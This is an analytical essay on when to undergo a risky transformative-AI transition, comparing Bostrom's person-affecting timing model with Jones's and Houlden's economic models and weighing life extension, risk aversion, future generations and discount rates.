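| Life expectancy after success | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Stopping threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 6% | 19.5 years |
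| 80 years | 50% | 10% | 15.7 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 15% | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 100% | 19% | 9.1 years |

If a successful transition brings only 60 years, undergoing it today gives an average of 30 remaining years, fewer than the 40 from never undergoing it. Waiting 19.5 years first gives about 50, so the transition is still worth undertaking, but only once it is fairly safe.

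As a successful transition becomes more valuable, the now-or-never threshold rises to 100%. But the stopping threshold cannot exceed B/(B + r), which is 19.2% here, because a more valuable transition also makes it worse to die while waiting.

We can also express this in years. Compared with an unlimited prize, a limited one lengthens the wait by

−ln(1 − A/C)/r

This comes to one year if success is worth ten times as much as the status quo, and five weeks if it is worth a hundred times as much. So people who disagree about whether success would be ten times or a million times as valuable should disagree about the date by no more than a year. The date depends much more on whether success is worth one and a half times as much or ten times.

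A better quality of life after success also shortens the wait, but by less when life expectancy rises more. Doubling quality of life cuts the wait from 19.5 years to 12.9 if life expectancy rises only to 60, and from 9.4 years to 9.2 if it rises to 1,400.

Quality matters more when people discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth less than twice as much as 40 years, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. Bostrom finds that, at this rate, doubling the quality of life shortens the wait from 11.3 years to 6.7. Making it ten times as good shortens the wait to 4.1 years, but no improvement can bring it below 3.6.

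### When extra years are worth less and less

So far the thousandth extra year has counted as much as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. To allow for this, he uses a utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

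Here x is the amount of life a person gets, adjusted for quality and discounting, and γ measures how quickly extra life loses value. If γ is zero, every year counts equally, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. With his main value of 0.26, they are worth about 14 times as much.

The γ of 0.26 comes from health economics. According to Bostrom, studies of how people value length of life typically find that utility grows as duration to the power of 0.65 to 0.85, which gives a γ between 0.15 and 0.35. With 3% discounting and doubled quality of life, a γ of 0.26 lengthens the optimal wait in his model from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

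About half of that increase comes from the way he applies the function. He averages the remaining life in each outcome and then takes the utility of that average, so a 10% chance of dying before the crossing enters the formula as a guaranteed 10% cut in lifespan. A risk-averse person minds the guaranteed cut less than the gamble. His method therefore gives less weight to death during the wait than to death at the crossing, although the person loses the same future either way. If we take the utility of each possible lifespan and then average the utilities, the best wait is about 7.6 years.

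Without discounting or a change in quality, risk aversion hardly affects the date at all:

| How people value extra years | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Constant relative risk aversion, γ = 0.26 | 93% | 9.5 years |
| Exponential utility | 84% | 9.7 years |
| Constant relative risk aversion, γ = 0.85 | 41% | 10.4 years |

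Bostrom uses the exponential function as a robustness check. Under this function, the total value of a life approaches a ceiling as the life gets longer. The last row describes someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. That person would refuse a 50% risk today even for 1,400 years of life, but would want to wait only a year longer than someone who values every year equally.

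### Can we extrapolate to 1,400 years?

Bostrom reports that power functions usually fit the health-economics data better than exponential ones, but those data concern lifespans that people can expect to have. Nobody has had to choose between 40 years and 1,400, and functions that give similar values over a few decades can differ widely over a thousand years. In the table, 1,400 years are worth 14 times as much as 40 years on the power function and about six times as much on the exponential one.

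Discounting at 3% makes the problem look smaller than it is, because 1,400 years at doubled quality are then worth only about 65 discounted quality-adjusted years, and the two functions give broadly similar dates. Bostrom notes that the exponential function can give much more cautious dates when the discount rate is low and the gain in quality is large.

A γ of 0.26 is also doubtful for more ordinary choices, since it implies that people would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. Many people who would refuse the coin flip would surely refuse this too. If so, the now-or-never threshold of 93% is much too high for them.

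Bostrom discusses a more radical "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer makes a person hardly better off. He suspects that people who find this attractive are thinking of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, which a successful transition might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life is still valuable after 70, but very little evidence about the value of an extra year after centuries of life.

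### When success brings wealth

Many technologies would make people richer without making them live much longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of his 2024 article, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk extra consumption can justify. In his first model, society chooses when to stop running an AI, rather than choosing a single crossing date. The AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, δ.

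To compare growth with risk, Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year, so the multiple, v, is about six. Society should keep running the AI while

δ × v < g

where g is the growth rate. The left side is the expected loss of life from another year, and the right side is the gain in consumption.

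As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Bostrom's γ is a different quantity, so a value of 2 in one model can't be compared with 0.26 in the other.

If the yearly risk is 1%, society should stop when v reaches ten:

| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
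|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption must then grow by a factor of 2.7 to raise v by one, so going from six to ten takes 40 years. When γ is 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches ten after consumption grows by only 57%.

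If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never turn the AI on, whichever of these values is right, because the stopping point would be a v of five and v is already six. The recommendation changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, so with γ = 1 a small error in the estimated risk could make the difference between running the AI for decades and not running it at all. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures.

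These results are cautious because policymakers put a high value on life. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

### Longer lives justify more risk than infinite wealth

The second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* is a now-or-never choice with a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Adopting AI either raises growth to 10% or immediately makes consumption infinite, and may also halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk society should accept.

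| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because consumption can raise the utility of a year of life only up to a limit. With γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of six in the model, and no amount of wealth can raise it above seven. Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity", though he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

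This limit doesn't apply to longer life. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as "in the same units", since both determine whether people are alive. In his example, halving mortality increases the value of the future by a third even if nobody gets richer, which is enough to justify a 25% existential risk.

With γ = 2, wealth alone could never make a year more than a sixth better than it is for the average American now, so the rest of Bostrom's doubling in quality of life would have to come from something else, such as better health. If life after success were only a sixth better, his best wait with 3% discounting would be 9.8 years instead of 6.7. With γ = 1, wealth alone could double the value of a year, but only by raising consumption about 400-fold.

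### Adding preparation to the growth model

In both of Jones's models, waiting never makes AI safer. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further. Tom Houlden's 2024 forum post extends *The AI Dilemma* to include this possibility and economic growth without AI.

Growth without AI makes running the AI less attractive. In the first model, stopping the AI also stops all growth. If consumption would instead keep growing by 2% a year without the AI, the AI adds less and extinction destroys a richer future. Houlden finds that this growth cuts the best run time from 37 years to 15 in one case with nearly logarithmic utility. In some other cases, society should no longer run the AI at all.

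He then considers a six-month pause that reduces the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming the AI would raise growth to 30%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses its value fairly slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the most favourable case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In most other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the benefit of added safety.

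Houlden also lets society choose the length of the pause, during which the yearly risk falls exponentially. He originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if safety progress was fast and either the discount rate was low or the value of consumption declined slowly. But in August 2025 he reported that his code had found local optima, which are better than nearby options but not necessarily the best overall, and that corrected code showed worthwhile pauses. The original table is therefore poor evidence against pausing.

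Suppose we add the usual curve to Jones's second model, with a one-time risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If γ is 2 and success makes consumption infinite, the best wait is about 36 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 1.1%. If success also halves mortality, the best wait is about 22 years, and the risk is then 5%. A transition that mainly brings wealth therefore has to be much safer before it is worth undergoing than one that also lengthens life.

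### If longer life comes late, only in part, or anyway

The case for an early date therefore depends heavily on life extension, which a successful transition might not bring quickly. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prompted a dispute about how long it would take. Showing that a treatment prevents ageing could take decades of human trials, however clever its inventor. A commenter agrees that a superintelligence couldn't run such trials in the usual way, but suggests that it could learn from trillions of experiments on miniature laboratory devices, from short-lived animals, and perhaps from simulating biology directly. Nobody knows whether these would be adequate substitutes for human trials.

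A delay between a successful crossing and the treatment isn't necessarily a reason to cross later. Suppose the delay is 20 years. In the basic model, average life after success falls from 1,400 years to about 865, but the best wait only increases from 9.4 years to 9.5. With the rising death rates from the life table, the best wait falls from 15.5 years to about 12. Each year of waiting still postpones the treatment by a year, but the people waiting for it are now 20 years older, so more of them die in that year. The effect reverses if the treatment comes so late that hardly anyone alive today would receive it, because they would then gain little from a successful crossing.

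Life extension might also never come. If a safe transition has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40, the now-or-never threshold is still 77% and the best wait is 11.5 years. These results assume that every year counts equally, which makes even a small chance of a very long life worth a lot. If additional years count for less, the threshold falls to 56% with γ = 0.26 and to 7% with γ = 0.85. Doubts about life extension therefore matter much more for people who place little value on very long lives.

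A successful transition is also worth less if people could get its benefits another way. If ordinary medicine had a 50% chance of giving them the same 1,400 years, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom's point about slow clinical trials is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it has to explain why treatments invented by a superintelligence would get through trials faster.

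## Deciding whose interests count

In most of the examples so far, the best date has been early because people die of ordinary causes during a delay. If people who may exist later also count, existential risk becomes the main danger of waiting, and the best date can be decades later.

In the table below, the starting risk is 50%, preparation removes 10% of it a year, the prize is very large and there is no discounting. Only the background hazard changes.

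| Whose danger sets the date | Background hazard | Best wait | Chance that a person alive today reaches success | Humanity's chance of success, at a hazard of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 2.5% a year | 9 years | 64% | 80% |
| Humanity, with an assumed existential risk | 0.1% a year | 38 years | 39% | 95% |
| Humanity, natural extinction only | 1 in 14,000 a year | 63 years | 21% | 94% |

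Waiting 38 years instead of 9 raises humanity's chance from 80% to 95% but lowers a living person's chance from 64% to 39%. People can therefore agree on every fact in the model and still disagree about the date by about three decades. The life table's rising death rates give a wait of 15.5 years for people alive today, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

The gap comes from life extension. If a technology removed the 0.1% extinction risk but left ordinary mortality at 2.5%, as a perfect defence against pandemics might, people alive today would gain very little from it. If they had to choose between now and never, they should accept a risk of at most 3.8%. If they could wait, their best wait would be about 40 years, slightly longer than humanity's 38. A person-affecting standard favours an early date only when the transition offers living people a large benefit.

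### The cost of delay to humanity

An impersonal standard might seem to favour moving even faster. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second.

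But extinction would lose all of those lives. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1% of it. One percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same share on average. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry notes that many people now use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom used it for the loss from delay.

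The ten million years is the delay that a given reduction in risk would justify, not a recommended wait. In the timing model, losing one year out of a billion is like adding a risk of one in a billion per year, which is a millionth of the assumed existential risk. The value lost through delay itself therefore has almost no effect on the best date. Even with no background risk, the best wait would be only about 170 years, because by then preparation would have cut the transition risk to about one in 100 million.

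The argument also supports delay only as long as waiting makes humanity safer. If the background existential risk were 1% a year, the best wait for humanity would fall from 38 years to about 17.

Bostrom had already considered the interests of living people in the 2003 paper. If none of them would survive long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years. That would be a disaster comparable to poverty or disease, and preventing it would be very important but not overwhelmingly so. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe, and would put more emphasis on speed. His 2026 paper works out this second case in detail.

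### Giving future people some weight

Many people care about future generations without thinking those generations should outweigh everyone alive. We can represent this view by adding the two chances of success, with humanity's chance multiplied by a weight, w. If w is 1, humanity's whole future after success counts as much as the future lives of everyone alive today.

| Weight on humanity's future (w) | Best wait | Transition risk at crossing |
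|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 years | 19% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 17% |
| 1 | 16 years | 9% |
| 10 | 31 years | 2% |
| 100 | 37 years | 1% |

This gives an intermediate date only if the total weight of future people has a limit. Giving each future person a small weight isn't enough. Even if each counted a billionth as much as a living person, the 10^23 people that the Virgo Supercluster could support at one time would together count more than 10,000 times as much as everyone alive today, and the best wait would be very close to 38 years.

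A commenter on Bostrom's post tries a limit of this kind, supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the basic example with 1,400 years of life, that would lengthen the wait from 9.4 years to about 19.6, cut the transition risk from 19% to 6%, and raise humanity's chance of success from 81% to 92%. The gain is large for a modest sacrifice because living people's expected lifespan changes slowly near the date that is best for them, while the transition risk is still falling quickly.

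### People born during the wait

If the transition is nine years away, every child under nine at the time will face its risks, but a calculation made today for existing people leaves those children out. Bostrom explains why a person-affecting view might exclude them. Any choice with a large effect on the future also changes which people are conceived. Future people typically wouldn't have existed under another choice, so they are no better or worse off than they would have been. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs.

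That reasoning applies before the children are conceived. Once they are born, they have as much to lose as anyone else, and a person-affecting calculation made then has to include them. Including them lengthens the 15.5-year wait from the life table, because each year's births bring down the average death rate. If that rate stays near 0.77% a year and each year's population decides for itself, the crossing happens after about 19 years.

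Bostrom worries about a more extreme version, in which the people in charge are always too young and healthy to want an early transition. By the time they grow old, a new group with its own reasons for delay may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably end the delay eventually, but it might not if a single country or an international body controlled the decision. In the basic model, the delay ends once preparation has made the transition safe enough for the young too.

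### Old and young, sick and healthy, poor and rich

People have an average of 40 years left to live, but this varies widely between them. The table shows the basic model's results for people with different constant death rates, assuming a 50% starting risk and 10% preparation.

| Expected remaining years without a transition | Best wait | Transition risk at crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50% |
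| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

Assuming a constant death rate still underestimates how long young people should want to wait, because they are very unlikely to die in the next two decades. If a 20-year-old's chance of dying reaches 0.4% a year at age 45, that person's best wait is about 25 years. A seriously ill person with five years left should want the transition immediately. No single date is right for both, even though both care only about living longer and agree about how dangerous the transition is.

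People with poor lives have less to lose and more to gain, so they too have reason to want an earlier transition. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. They are younger on average, which could be a reason to prefer waiting, but their youth only narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy.

Bostrom's claim that poor people should prefer an earlier date holds only if they get a reasonable share of the benefits. One commenter on his post doubts that they would receive them, and Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. If poor people had only a small chance of benefiting, their best date would be later, just as it is when life extension itself is doubtful.

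People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later date for the sake of her grandchildren, while her grandchildren might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A poor person usually gains more wellbeing from $100 than a rich person does, but a prioritarian would favour the poor person even if both gained the same amount of wellbeing.

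Bostrom argues that prioritarian weighting brings the best date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor generally want an earlier transition. The effect in the basic model is small. Suppose half the population has 20 years left and the other half has 60. If everyone counts equally, the best wait is 7.6 years. Doubling the weight of the people with 20 years left shortens it to 6.3 years, and doubling the weight of the other half instead lengthens it to 9.2. However strong the weighting, the best wait stays between 4.3 and 12.7 years, the waits the two groups would choose for themselves.

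The direction of the effect depends on how lifespan affects who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers four possibilities:

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Few remaining years | Mostly the old and the sick | Earlier |
| Few years already lived | The young | Later |
| A short total lifespan | People who will die young, and in rich countries the old more than the young | Earlier, at least in rich countries |
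| Dying before about 70 (the "full cup") | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects counting years already lived. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and the only available dose would let one of them live to 50. Counting years already lived gives the 10-year-old the stronger claim, which Bostrom finds implausible because both would live equally long without the treatment. He thinks their claims are equal or that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

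Counting total years treats the two as equals. It also gives extra weight to people who would otherwise die young, but they are hard to identify because old people have already survived the risks of earlier life, while young people may benefit from decades of medical progress. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, Bostrom expects people who are now around 80 to have the shortest total lifespans. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern less clear. If ordinary medicine achieved radical life extension in, say, 30 years, people who died before then would be much worse off than everybody else, and giving them priority would favour an earlier date.

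On the full-cup view, even the young have few years to gain. Suppose a 20-year-old can already expect to live 46 of the 50 years until 70. A safe transition could then add at most four years, so if the choice is between now and never, the highest acceptable risk is 8%. A 75-year-old has almost nothing to gain or lose in length of life. Improvements in quality still count, however. If life after success were twice as good, the 20-year-old could accept a risk of up to 54%.

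Bostrom distinguishes the full-cup view from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that people have a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be 500 years, but the cup would still be full at about 70. Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks its appeal comes from the illness and loneliness of old age today.

### What the framework leaves out

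Most critics of Bostrom's paper accept the arithmetic and object to what it counts. Jan Kulveit, in a comment on Bostrom's post, says that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom complains that the analysis measures well-being and ignores most preferences. It also leaves out people who don't exist yet, so it has no place for his concern for future generations.

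This objection works even on a person-affecting view. If living people want humanity to continue, extinction would thwart that wish as well as end their lives. Counting the wish among their interests would give humanity's survival some weight in the model and make the optimal date later.

Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences and says he wouldn't claim that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex view, or as one group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly whose members represent different ethical theories. He thinks it is worth working out the implications of each theory separately, as philosophers often do and as he did for the impersonal view in earlier papers.

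His critics reply that readers won't keep the parts separate. Kulveit expects people to use the narrow calculation to support a vague case for acceleration. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting himself up to retreat to the narrow claim whenever someone challenges the broader one, and holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first. The criticism has some merit, because although the title limits the paper to "existing people", Bostrom also writes, without that condition, that the appropriate analogy is surgery rather than Russian roulette. The analogy is reasonable for people who can die of old age, but for humanity as a whole it depends on an existential hazard that is far lower and much harder to estimate.

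How much people care about the distant future is disputed. Haggstrom thinks that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. He gives no survey evidence. A defender of the paper in the discussion of Bostrom's post replies that people's behaviour shows little concern for posterity, since birth rates are falling and politics is mostly about people alive now. But falling birth rates don't necessarily show a lack of concern, because a couple can want only one child and still care very much whether that child's world survives.

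Governments provide mixed evidence too. One commenter points out that they plan for nuclear waste and the climate far beyond current lifetimes. Bostrom answers that they spend much more on the current population, and that "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behaviour better than equal concern for all possible future people. Both can be right, because governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. Even a weight of 1 on humanity's whole future lengthens the wait from 9 years to 16.

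One harsher commenter likens the person-affecting stance to not wanting to die while being indifferent to killing others, and asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose each generation could take a gamble with a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, a 30% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of changing nothing. The gamble would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 164, so every generation would take it until it brought either long life or extinction. Humanity would then have a 75% chance of going extinct.

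This is a strong argument against using the person-affecting standard alone, but the charge of selfishness is unfair. As another commenter on Bostrom's post says, some very altruistic people hold person-affecting views because they think helping people who exist matters more than creating happy new ones. Another defender says that speculation about what may happen in millions of years is no reason to give negligible weight to the billions of people alive today. He adds that a pause would probably harm readers' own parents and families by delaying medical progress.

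Other commenters question the model's values for success and failure. Many people don't want to live for centuries, and some find the prospect repellent, so success would be worth much less to them. Failure could also be worse than death, for instance if a few people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as success is good, the best wait would be about 6.6 years longer, the same effect as doubling the transition risk.

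### Killing some people to extend the lives of others

In Bostrom's calculation, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. One commenter on Bostrom's post asks whether we should kill 97% of humanity if the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the killing would pass the now-or-never test, but almost everyone would find it horrifying.

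The commenter then argues that the original gamble is even worse. If 3% of people were certain to survive, they could have descendants and rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody alive. So anybody who rejects the killing and cares even slightly about future generations should also reject the gamble. The same argument applies at lower risks, such as the 19% at the best date in the basic example.

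Bostrom was replying to this comment when he denied that the now-or-never test makes a 97% risk acceptable. He also said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good by some measure. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes.

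These replies weaken the comparison. Much of the horror comes from the deliberate killing and from the survivors gaining at the expense of the people they killed, whereas with a shared risk everyone lives or dies together. But a shared gamble can also sacrifice some people's interests for others'. If the transition happens after nine years, a 20-year-old who would do better to wait 25 years has to take a much larger risk so that older people don't miss their chance.

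## Choosing a discount rate

Counting humanity's whole future moved the best date for the transition from about 9 years away to about 38, assuming that a benefit matters equally whenever it comes. If later benefits count for less, the best date can move back to within a decade. A discount rate is the rate at which a benefit loses weight for each year it is delayed. People discount for several reasons, which a timing model has to treat separately.

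### What goes into a discount rate

Economists often calculate the rate for public projects with a formula named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

social discount rate = ρ + η × growth

Here ρ is pure time preference, the discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later. The second term accounts for growing wealth, since extra money will be worth less to people in 50 years if they are richer. Growth is the yearly increase in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, as γ does in Jones's models. With a pure rate of 0.5%, growth of 1.6% and an η of 1, the social discount rate is 2.1%.

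The wealth term applies to money, but Bostrom's model counts years of life. Using the full 2.1% as ρ in the timing model would therefore discount years of life as if they were money. A year of life doesn't become less valuable when the person living it is richer, and in Jones's models it becomes more valuable. If a transition makes people richer, that gain belongs in q1, the quality of life after success.

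People also discount the future because they may not live to see it. In Bostrom's model, the background hazard already covers this, so ρ should contain only pure time preference. Suppose a person discounts later benefits by 3% a year in total, 2.5 points because they might die and 0.5 because they care less about later years. The correct ρ is 0.5%. Using 3% would double-count the risk of death before the transition and, afterward, keep discounting for a death rate that a successful transition would have removed.

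With a starting risk of 50% and preparation that removes 10% of it a year, this mistake lengthens the best wait from 9.7 to 11.3 years if life is as good after success as before, but shortens it from 8.7 to 6.7 years if life is twice as good.

The same mistake is possible for humanity as a whole. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% in his review of the economics of climate change. Mogensen explains in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that this rate stands for the yearly risk of human extinction and that Stern rejected pure time preference, though readers often describe the 0.1% as his rate of pure time preference. Binder's background hazard is also 0.1%, so a modeller who used both figures would count extinction twice and shorten humanity's best wait from 38 years to 31.

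### Why discounting can move the date either way

Whether impatient people should want the transition sooner depends on how good life is afterward, as the table shows. The starting risk is still 50%, preparation removes 10% of it a year, and success raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Best wait if life is equally good after success | If it is twice as good | If it is ten times as good |
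|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

Discounting makes success less valuable relative to present life. If life is equally good after success, a 3% discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%, which is a reason to wait until the transition is safer. But discounting also increases the loss from delay. At 3%, the value of a successful transition falls by 5.5% for each year of delay, compared with 2.5% from mortality alone.

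The reason to wait is stronger when life is equally good before and after the transition. A person who survives another year of waiting loses nothing, because that year would have been no better after the transition. The extra years from a successful transition are mostly decades away, when the person would otherwise be dead. But a catastrophe would take away next year too, and discounting makes next year a larger share of what the person stands to lose.

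If life would be much better after a successful transition, each year of waiting is a year without that improvement. This loss comes soon, so discounting hardly reduces it.

The effect changes direction when

q1/q0 = 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

In the example, this ratio is 1.23. If success makes life exactly 23% better, the best wait is 9.3 years whatever the discount rate. Discounting lengthens the wait if the improvement is smaller and shortens it if the improvement is larger. In Jones's model with γ = 2, wealth alone could improve life by at most a sixth, so discounting would lengthen the wait. Slower preparation raises the ratio. If preparation removes only 5% of the risk a year, success has to make life more than 47% better before discounting shortens the wait.

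### Discounting future generations

For humanity as a whole, even a low rate of pure time preference can change the best date for the transition by decades. The next table uses a background hazard of 0.1% a year. In the second column, success is worth so much that the value of life before the transition hardly matters, even after discounting. In the last column, success removes the background hazard but leaves life otherwise unchanged.

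| Pure time preference (ρ) | Best wait with a very large prize | Transition risk at that date | Humanity's chance of success | Best wait if success only prevents extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 years | 1% | 95% | 38 years |
| 0.1% | 31 years | 2% | 95% | 38 years |
| 0.5% | 21 years | 5% | 93% | 38 years |
| 1.5% | 13 years | 13% | 86% | 39 years |
| 3% | 7 years | 23% | 77% | 40 years |

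When the prize is very large, the stopping threshold is (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), so the background hazard m0 and the pure rate ρ affect it only through their sum. A hazard of 0.1% with a pure rate of 2.4% gives the same date as a hazard of 2.5% with no discounting, about nine years away. So someone who counts only living people, and thinks each year of waiting loses 2.5% of the prize because people die, can arrive at the same date as someone who counts every future generation but discounts later ones at 2.4% a year.

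The two dates are equal but have different justifications. Ordinary deaths during the wait are real losses to the people who die. The 2.4% doesn't represent anything that happens to anyone, so the early date is only as well supported as the claim that later people count for less.

The last column shows that discounting the future does not always favour speed. If success only prevents extinction, nearly all of its benefits are far in the future, so discounting reduces the risk worth taking for them. At a pure rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice is only about 3%. The short waits in the second column are correct only if success also soon brings a huge improvement in the number or quality of lives.

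### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey thought the pure rate should be zero. In 1928 he called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Many philosophers agree, including some who reject his utilitarianism, such as John Rawls. Simon Caney argues that when a person lives doesn't affect how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are. Giving someone less weight for being born in another century seems as wrong as doing so for being born in another country.

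Small yearly rates also compound into very large effects. Mogensen calculates that at 1.5% a year, a benefit to one person today would count as much as the same benefit to 1,710 people 500 years from now.

These arguments concern how we should treat other people, so they have less force against a person who prefers to enjoy good things earlier in their own life. That preference may be unwise, but it doesn't obviously wrong anyone. A nonzero ρ is therefore easier to defend in a model of one person's interests than in a model of humanity's future. But the person-affecting model is not purely about self-interest, because a government that uses it chooses one date for everybody.

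### Special obligations to the next generation

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument overlooks the reasons we have to care more about people close to us. He cares more about his wife than about any other person, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, parents can care more about their children than about their distant descendants without thinking that the descendants matter less in themselves. If this special concern fades with each generation, the result looks like pure time preference.

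The philosopher Derek Parfit raised two objections to this argument, and he and Tyler Cowen reprinted them in 1992. He said that special relationships make no difference when we are inflicting grave harms. He also said that a standard discount rate couldn't represent special concern, because a constant positive rate eventually makes our descendants count for almost nothing, and they should never count for less than living strangers.

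Mogensen rejects the first objection. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the case for doing so looks much weaker if the one is your own child. He accepts that the rate has to decline towards zero, but he doesn't think this defeats the case for discounting. Only the extra concern people have for their own families, beyond what they owe to everyone, fades.

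A further problem is that most people in the next generation aren't our children. Mogensen replies that people can have reasons as a group that they don't have individually. In his example, two strangers each have a child who is drowning, and someone unrelated to either of them is drowning too. The parents can save exactly two of the three by working together. Neither has any special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Similarly, everyone alive today might together have a special reason to care about the next generation.

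Special obligations seem a reasonable ground for caring more about people born soon, but they do little to support an early transition. Suppose that the next generation counts ten times as much as strangers do, and that the extra weight fades by 3% a year. In total, the extra weight is equivalent to 300 more years of human existence (9 divided by 0.03). If a successful transition could give humanity another million years, each counted at the full weight owed to strangers, those 300 make almost no difference, and the best wait stays close to 38 years. To get a much earlier date, we would have to discount the basic concern we owe to everyone, and special obligations don't justify that.

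### Observed choices and excessive demands

Another argument for a positive rate is that people prefer earlier benefits, and governments should respect what their citizens want. Economists who take this approach look at how much interest people demand to postpone consumption. William Nordhaus, Stern's main opponent in the climate debate, used a pure rate of 1.5%. His long-term social discount rate was about 4.5%, compared with Stern's 1.4%.

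But we can't infer the pure rate from an interest rate alone. If consumption grows by 2% a year, a social discount rate of 4.5% fits a pure rate of 1.5% with an η of 1.5 and a pure rate of 0.5% with an η of 2 equally well. These pure rates give humanity waits of 13 and 21 years, respectively. Moreover, people's saving decisions mostly show how they trade their own present consumption against their later consumption, which is weak evidence of how much a stranger's life should count in 200 years.

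A different worry is that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If every future person counts equally and there may be a vast number of them, a small benefit to the future could justify almost any sacrifice now. In the timing model, the sacrifice is that fewer people alive today would live to see a successful transition.

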